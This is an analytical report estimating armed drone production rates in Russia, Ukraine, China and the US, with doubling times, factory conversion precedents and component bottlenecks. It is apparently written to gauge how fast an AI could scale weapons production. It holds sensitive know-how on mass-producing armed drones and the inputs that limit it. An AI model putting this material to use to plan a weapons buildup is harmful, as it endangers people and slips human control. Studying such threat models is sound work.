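Il Post's *La fabbrica di droni russa che sta cambiando la guerra* (2026) gives two estimates for 2026 without reconciling them. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates 3,000 drones a month, and CSIS estimates 5,500. Decoys probably account for most of the gap. The CSIS figure is close to the average of 5,340 drones of all kinds that Russia launched each month from June to December 2025. About 60% of the drones launched late that year were armed, and 60% of the CSIS figure is 3,300, close to the Ukrainian estimate.

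The highest estimate is from October 2026. BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі*, drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, puts Alabuga's monthly capacity at more than 3,000 petrol-engined drones and more than 3,500 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s. The article cites a new American study for its account of Chinese industrial help, but not for the output figures. That study is very probably Cha and Kim's *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga* (2026), which CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute published that month. Cha and Kim give a capacity of more than 5,500 drones a month, citing the March satellite study, which had described the same number as reported production. They also cite a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia aims to build 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026.

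HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, separately estimated in August 2026 that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. The two figures are compatible if output rose by a sixth in two months. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the time to reach that rate at about two and a half years, counting from January 2024, when Ukrainian forces shot down one of the first jet-powered Shaheds. Counting from the Geran-4's first test launches in late 2025 would give eight to ten months. The longer period includes a year of sporadic trials and a model that Russia abandoned, but the shorter one omits what engineers learned from that work.

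Launch counts are a partial check on production estimates. Russia fired about 1,500 jet drones in July and 2,500 in August, according to Quwa's *Russia’s Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory*. Quwa also counts slightly under 5,000 launches of petrol-engined drones in July. That count very likely includes decoys, because Quwa's May figure of nearly 7,500 would otherwise leave room for almost no decoys in that month's total. If 60% of July's petrol-engined drones were armed, Russia fired up to 3,000 armed ones, which matches the October estimate. Adding the 1,500 jet drones gives at most about 4,500 armed launches that month. Petrol-engined launches kept falling in August while jet launches rose, so the October capacity of 6,500 is probably above actual output.

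| Period | Armed drones a month | Decoys a month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 240 | No figure | Output, Alabuga | Derived from EurAsian Times |
| January–September 2024 | 640 | No figure | Output, Alabuga | EurAsian Times |
| 2024 | About 170 | No figure | Output, Izhevsk | Defence Blog |
| 2025 | About 2,700 | About 1,900 | Launches, all plants | Anokhin |
| 2025 | Over 500 | No figure | Contract, Izhevsk | Defence Blog |
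| 2026 | 5,000 | About 4,200 | Reported aim, all plants | Ukrainian intelligence, in Cha and Kim |
| August 2026 | About 3,000 (jet only) | No figure | Output | HUR, in Euromaidan Press |
| October 2026 | Over 3,000 petrol, over 3,500 jet | No figure | Capacity, Alabuga | BlackSeaNews |

Most of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. UNITED24 Media is state media, HUR is a government agency, and the launch counts come from officials, who have reasons to stress the threat when they ask allies for air defences. Foreign coverage doesn't necessarily add independent confirmation. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) was written from Berlin but relied on the same HUR statement.

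### How fast did output double?

Alabuga's average monthly drone production rose from under 240 in 2023 to 640 in 2024, which is at least a 2.7-fold increase in a year and a doubling time of 8.5 months or less.

For 2025 the comparison has to cover the whole country, because launch counts are not broken down by plant. Alabuga's pace of 640 drones a month and Kupol's 2,000 drones imply a total of about 9,700 for 2024. Russia launched 32,200 armed drones in 2025, 3.3 times that number, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months. This probably overstates the growth, since Alabuga is likely to have sped up in late 2024.

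Growth then slowed. Launches stayed roughly flat through the second half of 2025, which Anokhin reads as a possible sign that production had levelled off or parts were short. They rose again in spring 2026, to 6,583 in April, of which 4,335 were armed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. If Russia meets its reported aim of 60,000 armed drones in 2026, that will be 1.9 times the 2025 total, a doubling time of about 13 months. Growth from 3,160 armed launches a month in late 2025 to a capacity of 6,500 a month eleven months later would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

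| Years compared | Russia, armed Shahed-type drones | Ukraine, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 8.5 months or less (Alabuga only) | 3.3 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | About 7 months | 9 months |
| 2025 to 2026 | 11–13 months | 8–12 months |

Ukraine's drone output grew much faster than Russia's at first, but by 2025–26 both were doubling at about the same pace. This suggests that an analyst can choose a starting rate for AI-directed production without first deciding whether the AI would use one giant site or many small ones. However, both countries buy many parts from China and may be running into the same limits, which weakens this evidence.

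Outside experts badly underestimated Alabuga's output. In September 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) calculated that the plant could supply another 4,700 drones by September 2025. Russia launched about 22,700 armed drones in the first nine months of 2025. Even if Kupol built 6,000 of them, the remainder is more than three times the forecast. Alabuga also met its original commitment of 6,000 drones about a year early.

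### Expansion to 2029

Russia is still expanding its drone complex at Alabuga. Zoria reported that satellite images published in September 2026 showed five new production halls there. The same month, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026) cited the German newspaper *Bild* as reporting an expansion of more than 1,000 hectares (10 square kilometres), over three times the 2.8 square kilometres the complex occupied in early 2026. The added area is not a reliable guide to output, because the new land is also for warehouses and transport, and Euromaidan Press noted that the purpose of the buildings seen in July's satellite images was still unknown.

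A nearby plant, Alabuga-Volokno, is Russia's only producer of the carbon fibre in the drones' airframes, according to *Росія розширює завод «Алабуга-Волокно»* (h.ua, 2026). *Russia's secret plan to supercharge kamikaze drone production* (Lanktree and Kine, 2026), a Politico report, describes internal documents from the plant's parent, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, that set out plans to produce another 500 tonnes of aerospace-grade fibre a year by 2029. The Ukrainian government and a US congressional committee both judged the documents authentic, and satellite images show workers clearing the site.

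David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, not Rosatom, estimated that the extra fibre could supply the widely quoted 28,000 more drones a year, according to the Ukrainian summary *Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів* (2026). *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes this as a possible 78% rise in output, which assumes present capacity of 36,000 drones a year, or 3,000 a month. If Alabuga can already build 6,500 a month, 28,000 more a year would be a rise of only 36%.

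Either way, the planned growth is slow compared with recent growth. A 78% rise over three years is a doubling time of about 43 months. Russia may mainly want to replace imported fibre, which the documents list as one aim, or it may expect growth to slow a great deal.

### One complex against many small makers

The division between the two countries' production models is only approximate. Russia also makes FPV drones, in far larger numbers than Gerans. Vladimir Putin said in 2025 that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024, compared with official and press counts of 1.7 to 2.2 million for Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service later put Russia's plan for 2025 at about 2 million FPV drones. Ukraine also builds long-range drones, but without a plant like Alabuga. Zelensky's August figure of 300 a day would mean Ukraine was making or launching about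 9,000 a month, more than Alabuga's claimed capacity, though his total may include decoys and smaller models.

Large orders and local production sharply cut the cost of a Geran. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia at first paid Iran more than $370,000 a drone, and that the price fell to about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. It also reports that Ukrainian intelligence put the cost at Alabuga at about $70,000. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) cites a CSIS estimate of $35,000. Much of the first drop probably came from a bulk discount and the removal of Iran's profit, so it is weak evidence of factory efficiency. Costs have since risen again with the jet-powered Geran-4, which Quwa puts at over $100,000, about twice the cost of a Geran-2.

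Measured by the value of their output, Ukraine's dispersed FPV drone industry and Russia's concentrated Alabuga programme are about the same size. Ukraine's estimated 8.5 million FPV drones a year come to about 700,000 a month, more than 100 times Alabuga's 6,500. At about $480–600 for a new FPV drone, Ukraine's monthly output is worth roughly $340–425 million. At $50,000 for a Geran-2 and $100,000 for a jet model, Alabuga's monthly output at full capacity would be worth about $500 million.

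Small makers can start production faster. They could begin in home workshops, whereas Alabuga needed a foreign licence, two big halls and ten months before regular production started. A large complex is better placed to attempt a harder product. The Geran-4 required a new airframe and new production lines, and CSIS says Russia cut back attack drone production during the conversion. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June* reports that launches fell from a record 8,150 in May 2026 to 5,749 in June, and mentions the switch to jet models as one possible reason.

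Engineers can test a change to Alabuga's drones quickly, but making it standard can take much longer. CSIS describes an adaptation cycle of weeks, in which engineers try improvised additions in combat and keep what works. In its own example of a success, a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail in November 2023, but it was 19 months before almost all Gerans carried a standard version, in June 2025.

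Robert Tollast argues in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* that the jet drones, which many people have mistaken for a swift adaptation, came from years of industrial strategy. Ukraine's manufacturers had meanwhile focused mostly on cheap interceptor drones, which are unlikely to catch a jet. Ukrainian analysts warned of the change in early 2025, but nobody acted on the warning. According to Quwa, Ukraine's interception rate against Gerans fell from about 92% in June 2026 to 87% in July, so the share getting through rose from about 8% to 13%.

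Concentrating production also gives the enemy one very valuable target. Workers hung metal netting over Alabuga's two main halls in the summer of 2023, and in 2026 Russia began building two rings of towers around the production area, probably to hold more mesh. According to Il Post, the site has air defences, and an underground section is reportedly under construction. Ukraine's firms protect themselves mainly by staying scattered and secret. Each is easier to destroy, but losing one would remove only a small part of the country's output.

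## How much could civilian factories add if they were converted?

Neither Ukraine nor Russia had a large civilian drone industry to convert, so both built most of their capacity during the war. China has one, and China, Europe and the United States also have car plants that make millions of machines far more complicated than drones. If such factories could switch to weapons within months, estimates based on the recent wartime doubling times of 8 to 13 months would understate how quickly an AI could increase production with them.

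### How many drones do civilian makers build?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Output has been growing slightly more slowly than an exponential trend, so the next doubling may take longer than the recent 33 months. In their thesis, *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions*, three US Marines, Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert (2025), put China's share of world production at roughly 70–80%.

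The Chinese company DJI dominates civilian drone sales. The industry website The Drone Girl (2025) gives it an estimated 70–80% of the global civilian market, while *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* (Miller, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) cites about 90% for small commercial drones. DJI is privately owned and doesn't publish its total drone production, but its farming division reported shipping more than 200,000 agricultural drones in 2025 by mid-November (Xinhua, *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance*, 2025).

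Outsiders have to work from partial counts. The investor-research site Sacra cites 433,407 commercial drones registered in the US, the vast majority made by DJI. Chinese owners registered 608,000 new drones in the first half of 2024, according to Gonzalez and colleagues. National registers leave out exported and unregistered drones. Market-research firms also track shipments by product. One count, reported by eCommerceNews Asia, found that DJI shipped more than 10 million handheld cameras in 2025, but that figure excludes drones.

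DJI's 70–80% market share suggests it built around 7 million drones, after subtracting Ukraine's and Russia's military drones from the total of 16 million. Those two countries probably built about 6.5 million in 2025 (4.5 million in Ukraine, and 2 million in Russia if it met its plan), which leaves about 9.5 million. Applying DJI's share to all 16 million would give 11–13 million. DJI's output could be below 7 million if the published shares measure revenue, because its drones cost more than the toys that many rivals sell.

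By July 2026 Ukraine was building drones at a claimed rate of 10 million a year, about as many as all the world's civilian makers built in 2025. If every civilian drone factory switched to military drones without changing its output, together they would add about 10 million a year. Any much larger increase would have to come from factories that don't make drones today.

### The claim of a billion drones a year

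Feldmann and Keselman (2025) make the boldest published estimate of what converted factories could produce. In *Factories First*, they claim that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to build one billion armed drones annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They calculate that the drones would need less than 1% of China's assembly capacity, less than 5% of its battery output and a fraction of its circuit-board capacity. Feldmann founded a manufacturing company, and Keselman lectures at MIT's business school.

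The paper does not show its calculation for China, but it gives inputs for building the same billion drones in the United States, which allow a partial reconstruction.

| Input | Feldmann and Keselman's figure | What a billion drones would then need |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | About one pound of moulded plastic each | 1 billion pounds, or 0.8% of the 130 billion the US makes |
| Batteries | 0.25 terawatt-hours in all | 250 watt-hours a drone, and 31% of projected US capacity |
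| Motors | About $30 each | 4 billion motors, at four a drone, for $120 billion |
| Assembly | About ten parts a drone | 10 billion parts, against 300 billion in US-built cars |

Feldmann and Keselman give "approximately 1 percent" for American car plants, but ten billion parts is 3.3% of 300 billion. Their figure for China is roughly right if a drone has only ten parts, since China builds about three times as many cars. A drone probably has more, because a quadcopter's motors and propellers alone account for eight.

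The battery figure is further off. China would have to make more than 5 terawatt-hours of batteries a year for 0.25 terawatt-hours to be under 5% of its output, but Denain and Rivière put world output at about 2. By their estimate, a billion drones would use an eighth of the world's annual battery output. Feldmann and Keselman may have assumed a smaller battery for the Chinese drones, or counted what China's battery plants could make at full capacity.

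Even with these corrections, the materials look available, and that is the strongest part of the claim. The weaker part is the inference that industry could make the drones within a year because they would use only a small share of its capacity. Before a car plant could switch even 1% of its capacity to drones, somebody would have to design a drone for moulding and machine assembly, make the tools, move workers, and find suppliers for whatever the plant does not already make. The calculation also leaves out warheads, pilots, and testing against jamming.

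Raising annual output from 16 million drones to a billion within a year would take six doublings, or one every two months. At its fastest, in 2024, Ukraine's output doubled every 3.3 months, starting from only about 100,000 drones a year. China would have to double faster than that from a base more than a hundred times larger. Denain and Rivière think a billion a year would be hard to reach even three years after a surge in demand.

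A government would also have to buy the drones. At the $500 price that Feldmann and Keselman use for a quadcopter, a billion a year would cost $500 billion, roughly twice China's official defence budget for 2025. Chinese factories might build them for much less, but they would still need government orders. Ukraine's drone makers had idle capacity in 2025 because their government did not order enough. A billion drones a year is also more than 100 times what Ukraine is thought to use, in the most drone-heavy war so far.

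China, however, would have a head start. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, found Chinese firms at civilian trade shows offering products with little obvious civilian use, including radar-absorbing coatings, 100-kilometre data links, and a target-recognition module for FPV drones. RUSI (2025) reports that China has been directing drone production to Russia and away from Ukraine, so the state already has some control over where the industry's drones go. These findings make it more believable that Chinese makers could switch quickly, but neither source gives production numbers.

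The same paper is more cautious about the United States. It estimates that the country could have a line making a million drones a year within 12 months, then reach 10 million a year in year three and 100 million by year five. That is an annual multiplier of about 3.2, or a doubling time of 7 months, held for four years. Ukraine's growth since 2024 has been a little slower and has lasted less time. The paper proposes that Congress pay $25–30 billion over the five years. If output rose smoothly between the milestones, the total would be about 146 million drones, or $170–205 per drone. Four motors at $30 each would take up $120 of that.

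### What happened in earlier surges

The best check on such claims is the record of earlier demand shocks. Denain and Rivière tabulate six. The table adds to their figures the doubling time that each "after" figure implies and the ratio between the two multipliers.

| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
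| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

No industry in the table increased its output fivefold in a year, and the billion-drone claim would require a more than sixtyfold increase. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to build with the full backing of the US government. American production also dropped sharply once the war ended and the orders stopped.

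Denain and Rivière cite the drone build-up as an example of their 1.4 to 2.2 range, but its ratio was 1.2, below the range, and rubber's was 4.7, above it. Only planes, tanks and shells support the range.

The multiplier in the drone row is also far below Ukraine's growth. KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Ukraine's drone segment grew by 137% in 2025, a multiplier of 2.4. Denain and Rivière put the underlying data in a separate notes document, and the main report does not define the row beyond its label.

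The label "World FPV drone production" is hard to believe. If annual output had passed two million after growing 1.32-fold in each of two years, it would have started at more than a million in 2022, when the Ukrainian state bought 500 FPV drones. The row makes much more sense as a count of all drones, and a rough calculation supports this. If output grew 1.32-fold to reach 16 million in 2025, it was about 12.1 million in 2024. Ukraine and Russia built perhaps 3.7 million drones in 2024 and 6.5 million in 2025, so output everywhere else would have grown from 8.4 million to 9.5 million. That is a multiplier of 1.13, close to the 1.11 the row gives for the years before the war.

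Continued slow growth in the large civilian market probably diluted fast growth in the smaller military one, so the total grew at a rate between the two. The calculation relies on Putin's round number for 2024 and a Russian plan for 2025, and Denain and Rivière may not have counted every military drone.

Their general method gives a better answer than their drone row. World drone output was growing 1.29-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Output would then double every 8 to 14 months, close to the drone war's recent 8 to 13 months. Planes, tanks and shells therefore point to about the same pace as the drone war, which is some reason to think the pace isn't peculiar to drones or to Ukraine. Neither set of cases can show whether the whole world's output could grow that fast, because each wartime industry could draw on an outside economy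 much larger than itself.

### Ford and the bomber plant

Feldmann and Keselman offer Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan as a model for drones. They write that the Roosevelt administration guaranteed the government would buy every B-24 bomber if Ford built one an hour, but didn't design the bomber itself. The guarantee eventually worked, but it took more than a year, which suggests that converting factories to make drones could too.

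In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building B-24s largely by hand, and sketched a plant that could make one every hour. The government backed the idea within weeks, and Ford broke ground in April 1941, before the United States entered the war. The first complete bomber left the line in autumn 1942, about a year and a half later, and Ford finished only 56 that year. The plant did not reach one bomber an hour until spring 1944, three years after construction began. By the end of the war it had produced more than 8,600, including kits that other companies assembled.

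Most of the delay came from design, tooling and labour rather than from putting up the building. Consolidated's drawings were not precise enough for mass production, so Ford's engineers had to redraw the plane part by part. They then cut hard steel dies for stamping the parts, as they would for a car, and every design change meant altering dies. The Army asked for changes constantly because crews in combat kept finding faults. Eventually it let the line keep running and sent finished planes to separate centres for modification, much as Ukrainian units now rework drones after delivery. Ford also struggled to find and keep workers, because the plant needed more than 42,000 people at its peak and stood in farmland with little housing nearby.

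Willow Run was a new plant where Ford used its existing engineers and methods. Existing plants could switch faster when the weapon suited them. Cadillac stopped making cars in February 1942 and finished its first light tank about two months later, because the Army had already adapted the tank to take Cadillac engines and transmissions.

A drone is far simpler than a bomber, and a factory that makes camera drones is closer to Cadillac's position than to Ford's. A car plant has to change more than a camera-drone factory does. According to Defense News (2026), Renault is redesigning an attack drone called Toutatis with fewer components and an injection-moulded body, because the current 3D-printed version is too expensive and slow to make in volume. One speaker in the report said that making a drone in a start-up is not the same as making one that production-line robots can reproduce in very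 large numbers. DroneLife (2026) adds that having factory space does not guarantee a supply of batteries, chips and cameras.

France wants Renault to build enough drones for training and have the capacity to surge, rather than build millions now. Officials told Defense News that large stockpiles could soon be obsolete. This is a sensible plan for a government that expects some warning. Much of the world's capacity to make drones may therefore not appear in output figures until someone orders them.

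An AI directing such a conversion could shorten some of the delays at Willow Run much more than others. Redrawing thousands of parts and rescheduling the line after each change is engineering work, and a capable AI might do in days what took Ford's staff many months. Good planning would also speed up cutting steel dies and recruiting tens of thousands of workers, but by much less.

### The American programme

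The United States is trying to create a mass market for attack drones under peacetime conditions, without taking over any factories. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones in quantity. The resulting Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to spend over four rounds. In each round, called a Gauntlet, military operators fly competing models, and the best receive orders. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that the program aimed to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. They expected the number of winning firms to fall from about 12 in the first round to between three and five in the last, as orders grew and prices fell.

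At the rate estimated for 2026, Ukraine would make the Drone Dominance programme's target of 200,000 drones in about nine days. The programme's budget divided by that target is $5,500 a drone, around ten times what an FPV drone costs in Ukraine. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives a starting price of $5,000, falling to about $3,000.

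American capacity also started low. Gonzalez and colleagues found that the largest maker on the Pentagon's list of approved drones could build only 4,000 a month. An earlier programme, Replicator, received more than $500 million in 2024 and aimed to field several thousand drones by August 2025. Miller and colleagues could not establish whether it met that target.

The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, and DroneXL (2026) reported that the winners would have five months to deliver. The programme publishes a tracker of its progress. In June, officials were still saying that 30,000 drones had been ordered, while the tracker showed only 20,000 (Breaking Defense, *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*, 2026). Roblin (2026) checked again on 25 August in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet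 1 Winners*. Harper (2026) reported the results of the second round in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

| Date in 2026 | Drones ordered | Drones delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30,000 planned | None | West and Metz |
| June | 20,000 | 2,960 shipped, of which 1,040 accepted | Breaking Defense |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 | Roblin |
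| September | About 60,000 more planned | No figure | Harper |

By late August, more than five months after the contest, the makers had delivered 60% of what the Pentagon had ordered. Only three of the 11 firms had finished. Some of the delivered drones, including all of those from three companies, had not yet been inspected.

Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts, not a lack of money or effort. US law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, and American and allied suppliers make too few motors, batteries, sensors and electronic parts to replace them. Before the contest, Lund and Obeng (2025) had reached a similar view in *Scaling Drone Manufacturing Through the Gigafactory Model*, naming battery cells, rare-earth magnets and specialised electronics as the weak points.

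The Pentagon knew this when it designed the programme. It wanted large orders to expose the shortages and give suppliers a reason to expand, and West and Metz warned the Senate that the first order might strain suppliers. Officials also expected to refuse motors and batteries from China and other listed countries starting in the second round, which makes the shortage worse in the short run. So the programme is weak evidence about how fast money can raise output, though it is better evidence for cases where the buyer is also trying to replace its main supplier.

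Orders of this size also give a manufacturer little reason to build a big plant. According to Roblin, the first-round winners received contracts for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each. The Ukrainian factory that makes 10,000 a month could build that many in less than two weeks. Some of the designs did not suit mass production either. Skycutter, a partnership between British and Ukrainian firms, submitted the top-scoring entry, and one person quoted in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) called many of the rival drones "quite overengineered".

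The Pentagon separately spent about $782 million in 2026 on some 25,000 systems for US forces in the Middle East, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were long-range attack drones. Ukraine makes or launches that many long-range drones in four or five days, if Zelensky's August figure is right.

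There are signs that the American effort is starting to work. Neros, the firm that finished its order first, received another for 2,000 drones. Only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while in the second, according to Harper, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Planned orders would also grow at a wartime pace, doubling roughly every 8 months from 30,000 drones in the first round to the Department of War's goal of 150,000 in the last, about 18 months later.

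The Pentagon's start is not slow compared with Ukraine's either. The Army of Drones had delivered 2,124 drones after its first year, during a war, while the Pentagon had 13,440 about 13 months after Hegseth's order. Ukraine's deliveries then rose to more than a million in 2024, but by then its army was using up drones as fast as it could get them, and its manufacturers were free to buy Chinese parts.

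## Which parts and materials would limit output?

The first American order for attack drones ran late, even though it needed little rare-earth magnet material. The motors of a small quadcopter contain about 40 grams of rare-earth magnet, so the 22,320 drones that the Pentagon had ordered by August 2026 needed less than one tonne, out of roughly 200,000 tonnes that the world makes each year. Roblin thought a shortage of parts was the likely cause of the delay, and motors were among the scarce parts.

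Denain and Rivière consider the whole world's supply and find that most robot parts would not hold back production even if it grew 10 or 100 times. For drones, they name only propellers and possibly chips as eventual constraints. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* considers the supply one country can get and finds weak points almost everywhere: in carbon fibre and other structural materials, motors, batteries, semiconductors and logistics. It warns that carbon fibre production "cannot be surged". The two analyses disagree mainly because of this difference in scope.

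### How many drones could world supply support?

A *component ceiling* is the number of drones that the world's present output of one part could supply if all of it went to drones. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so if each drone needs a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, the battery ceiling is 8 billion drones a year. Denain and Rivière stress that such ceilings are theoretical, because phones and cars would still need some of the same parts.

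The table below works out the ceilings for small quadcopters. It assumes that each drone has:

- 250 watt-hours of battery, as Feldmann and Keselman's totals imply
- one camera, three motion or pressure sensors and ten simple processors
- four propellers, and four motors with 10 grams of magnet each
- 150 grams of carbon fibre in the frame
- one kilogram of military explosive, a round number for the arithmetic
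- 3 km of optical fibre on average, because 15% of the drones trail a 20 km cable and the rest use radio

The world totals for batteries, cameras and sensors come from Denain and Rivière, and the total for carbon fibre comes from CSIS. The optical fibre total is 2026 demand minus the expected shortfall, as estimated by the research firm TrendForce and reported by 蘇 (2026) in *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨*. The totals for magnets and processors are round industry estimates and could easily be off by a third. For propellers, the table counts only the four on each of the 16 million drones built in 2025. The explosives total is a rough estimate based on artillery production, explained below.

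| Input | World output a year | Share for 10 million drones | Share for 100 million | Share for 1 billion | Component ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and pressure sensors | 31 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 10 billion drones |
| Batteries | 2 billion kWh | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% | 8 billion |
| Cameras | 7 billion | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14% | 7 billion |
| Rare-earth magnets | 200,000 tonnes | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 5 billion |
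| Simple processors | 30 billion | 0.3% | 3% | 33% | 3 billion |
| Carbon fibre | 150,000 tonnes | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1 billion |
| Optical fibre | 400 million km | 8% | 75% | 750% | 130 million |
| Military explosives | 50,000 tonnes | 20% | 200% | 2,000% | 50 million |
| Drone propellers | 64 million | 63% | 630% | 6,300% | 16 million |

Building ten million drones a year, Ukraine's claimed rate, would use a negligible share of the world's batteries, cameras and magnets, even if one of those estimates were off by a factor of ten. Building a billion a year would take a noticeable share of every input. The three inputs that would limit output first have small markets or strong demand from other buyers, and the reasons for their limits are quite different.

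Other robots face a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière calculate that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. A quadcopter needs no such gears because its motors turn the propellers directly.

### Motors and magnets

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. CSIS estimates that each small motor contains 5–15 grams of these magnets. It cites a US Department of Commerce report that about 90% of the world's sintered magnets, the kind used in drone motors, come from China. Mining the metal elsewhere does not help much, because the finishing steps moved to China two decades ago.

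*Drones*, a 2025 RUSI paper by Tollast, estimates with the drone expert Michael Dewhirst that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced plans to buy could need 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. At 40 grams per drone, that is enough for about 14 million small drones, or fewer if many are large. The 576 tonnes would be almost 30% of what Europe expected to make in 2025, which was 2,000 tonnes. Europe's output could in principle supply 50 million small drones, but the early orders went to carmakers. Wind farms also compete for magnets. A turbine can contain several hundred kilograms, and 400 kg is enough for 10,000 small drones.

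The supply of non-Chinese magnets is a bigger obstacle than their price. Dewhirst told Tollast that they would come "at ten times the cost". If Chinese magnets cost about $70 a kilogram, that adds roughly $25 to a $500 drone, which a country at war would pay. But American factories covered only about 10% of US magnet demand in 2025, and some of the experts Tollast interviewed, including one from a magnet company, did not expect shortages to ease soon. Motors and batteries could also be hard to get. According to Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, experts think it could take a decade or more to build the infrastructure to mass-produce them in the United States.

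Winding copper and fitting it around the magnets is much easier, and hobbyists can do it by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone firm Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty is making 10,000 identical motors at a fixed cost, and that Chinese manufacturers had spent 30 years getting better at it. An AI that managed factories might learn to do this faster than a new human firm, but it would still need the magnets.

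### Batteries, chips and cameras

Most of the world's batteries go into vehicles, and China makes most of the cells. According to CSIS, China also refines about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for battery anodes. CSIS thinks even a modest export control could disrupt drone assembly within weeks. New battery factories take about as long to build as other factories, so China can add them much faster than the West.

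The best-known wartime battery shortage came from Chinese sanctions, not from a limit on world output. In late 2024 China blacklisted the American drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration its batteries. Tollast notes that these were the same kind of cells used in electric cars.

Chips come closer to limiting output. The flight controller, the circuit board that keeps a drone stable, runs on cheap processors that are also used in washing machines and cars and are made with old manufacturing techniques. There are plenty for 100 million drones, but a billion would take about a third of the world's output, and a new chip plant usually takes years to build and qualify. This may be why Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible constraint for drones. CSIS worries about more specialised chips, such as the amplifiers in radio links, which come from a handful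 of Western plants that also take years to expand.

The low end of the chip market is hard to separate from China. STMicroelectronics, a European company whose processors are an industry standard in flight controllers, has recently expanded production in China to keep costs down. In a US Commerce Department survey that Tollast cites, 44% of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. In 2025, a flight controller and speed controller that met the American rules on Chinese parts cost more than $180 together, while a Ukrainian supplier sold a comparable Chinese pair for $70.

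Ordinary cameras are plentiful because every phone has several, but thermal cameras, which let pilots find people and vehicles at night, are scarce. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million, according to Andrii Taganskyi of the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems (quoted in Kullab 2026, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, Associated Press). Europe's entire output would therefore meet only 15% of Ukraine's need. Lenses are also a problem because many contain germanium, a metal that China has in abundance. A consultant told Tollast that one North American camera maker was having major difficulty getting any, and South Korea's sensor makers also depend on Chinese germanium.

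Only some drones need thermal cameras, so a shortage of them would not stop production of daytime drones. But an army or an AI with too few thermal cameras would lose much of its ability to fight at night.

### Propellers and carbon fibre

Propellers have the lowest ceiling in the table because hardly anything except a drone uses them, so manufacturers make only about as many as the drone industry buys. Finished drone motors are also made roughly to the drone industry's demand. Cameras, batteries and processors go into billions of other products, so factories already make far more of them than drones could use. Once orders rise, a factory that moulds plastic parts can make propellers. Denain and Rivière think propellers are much easier to scale than precision gears, though they say a billion drones a year by the end of 2030 would take a very large expansion. The propeller ceiling is best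 read as a measure of how many new moulds and machines a surge would need, rather than of how hard propellers are to make.

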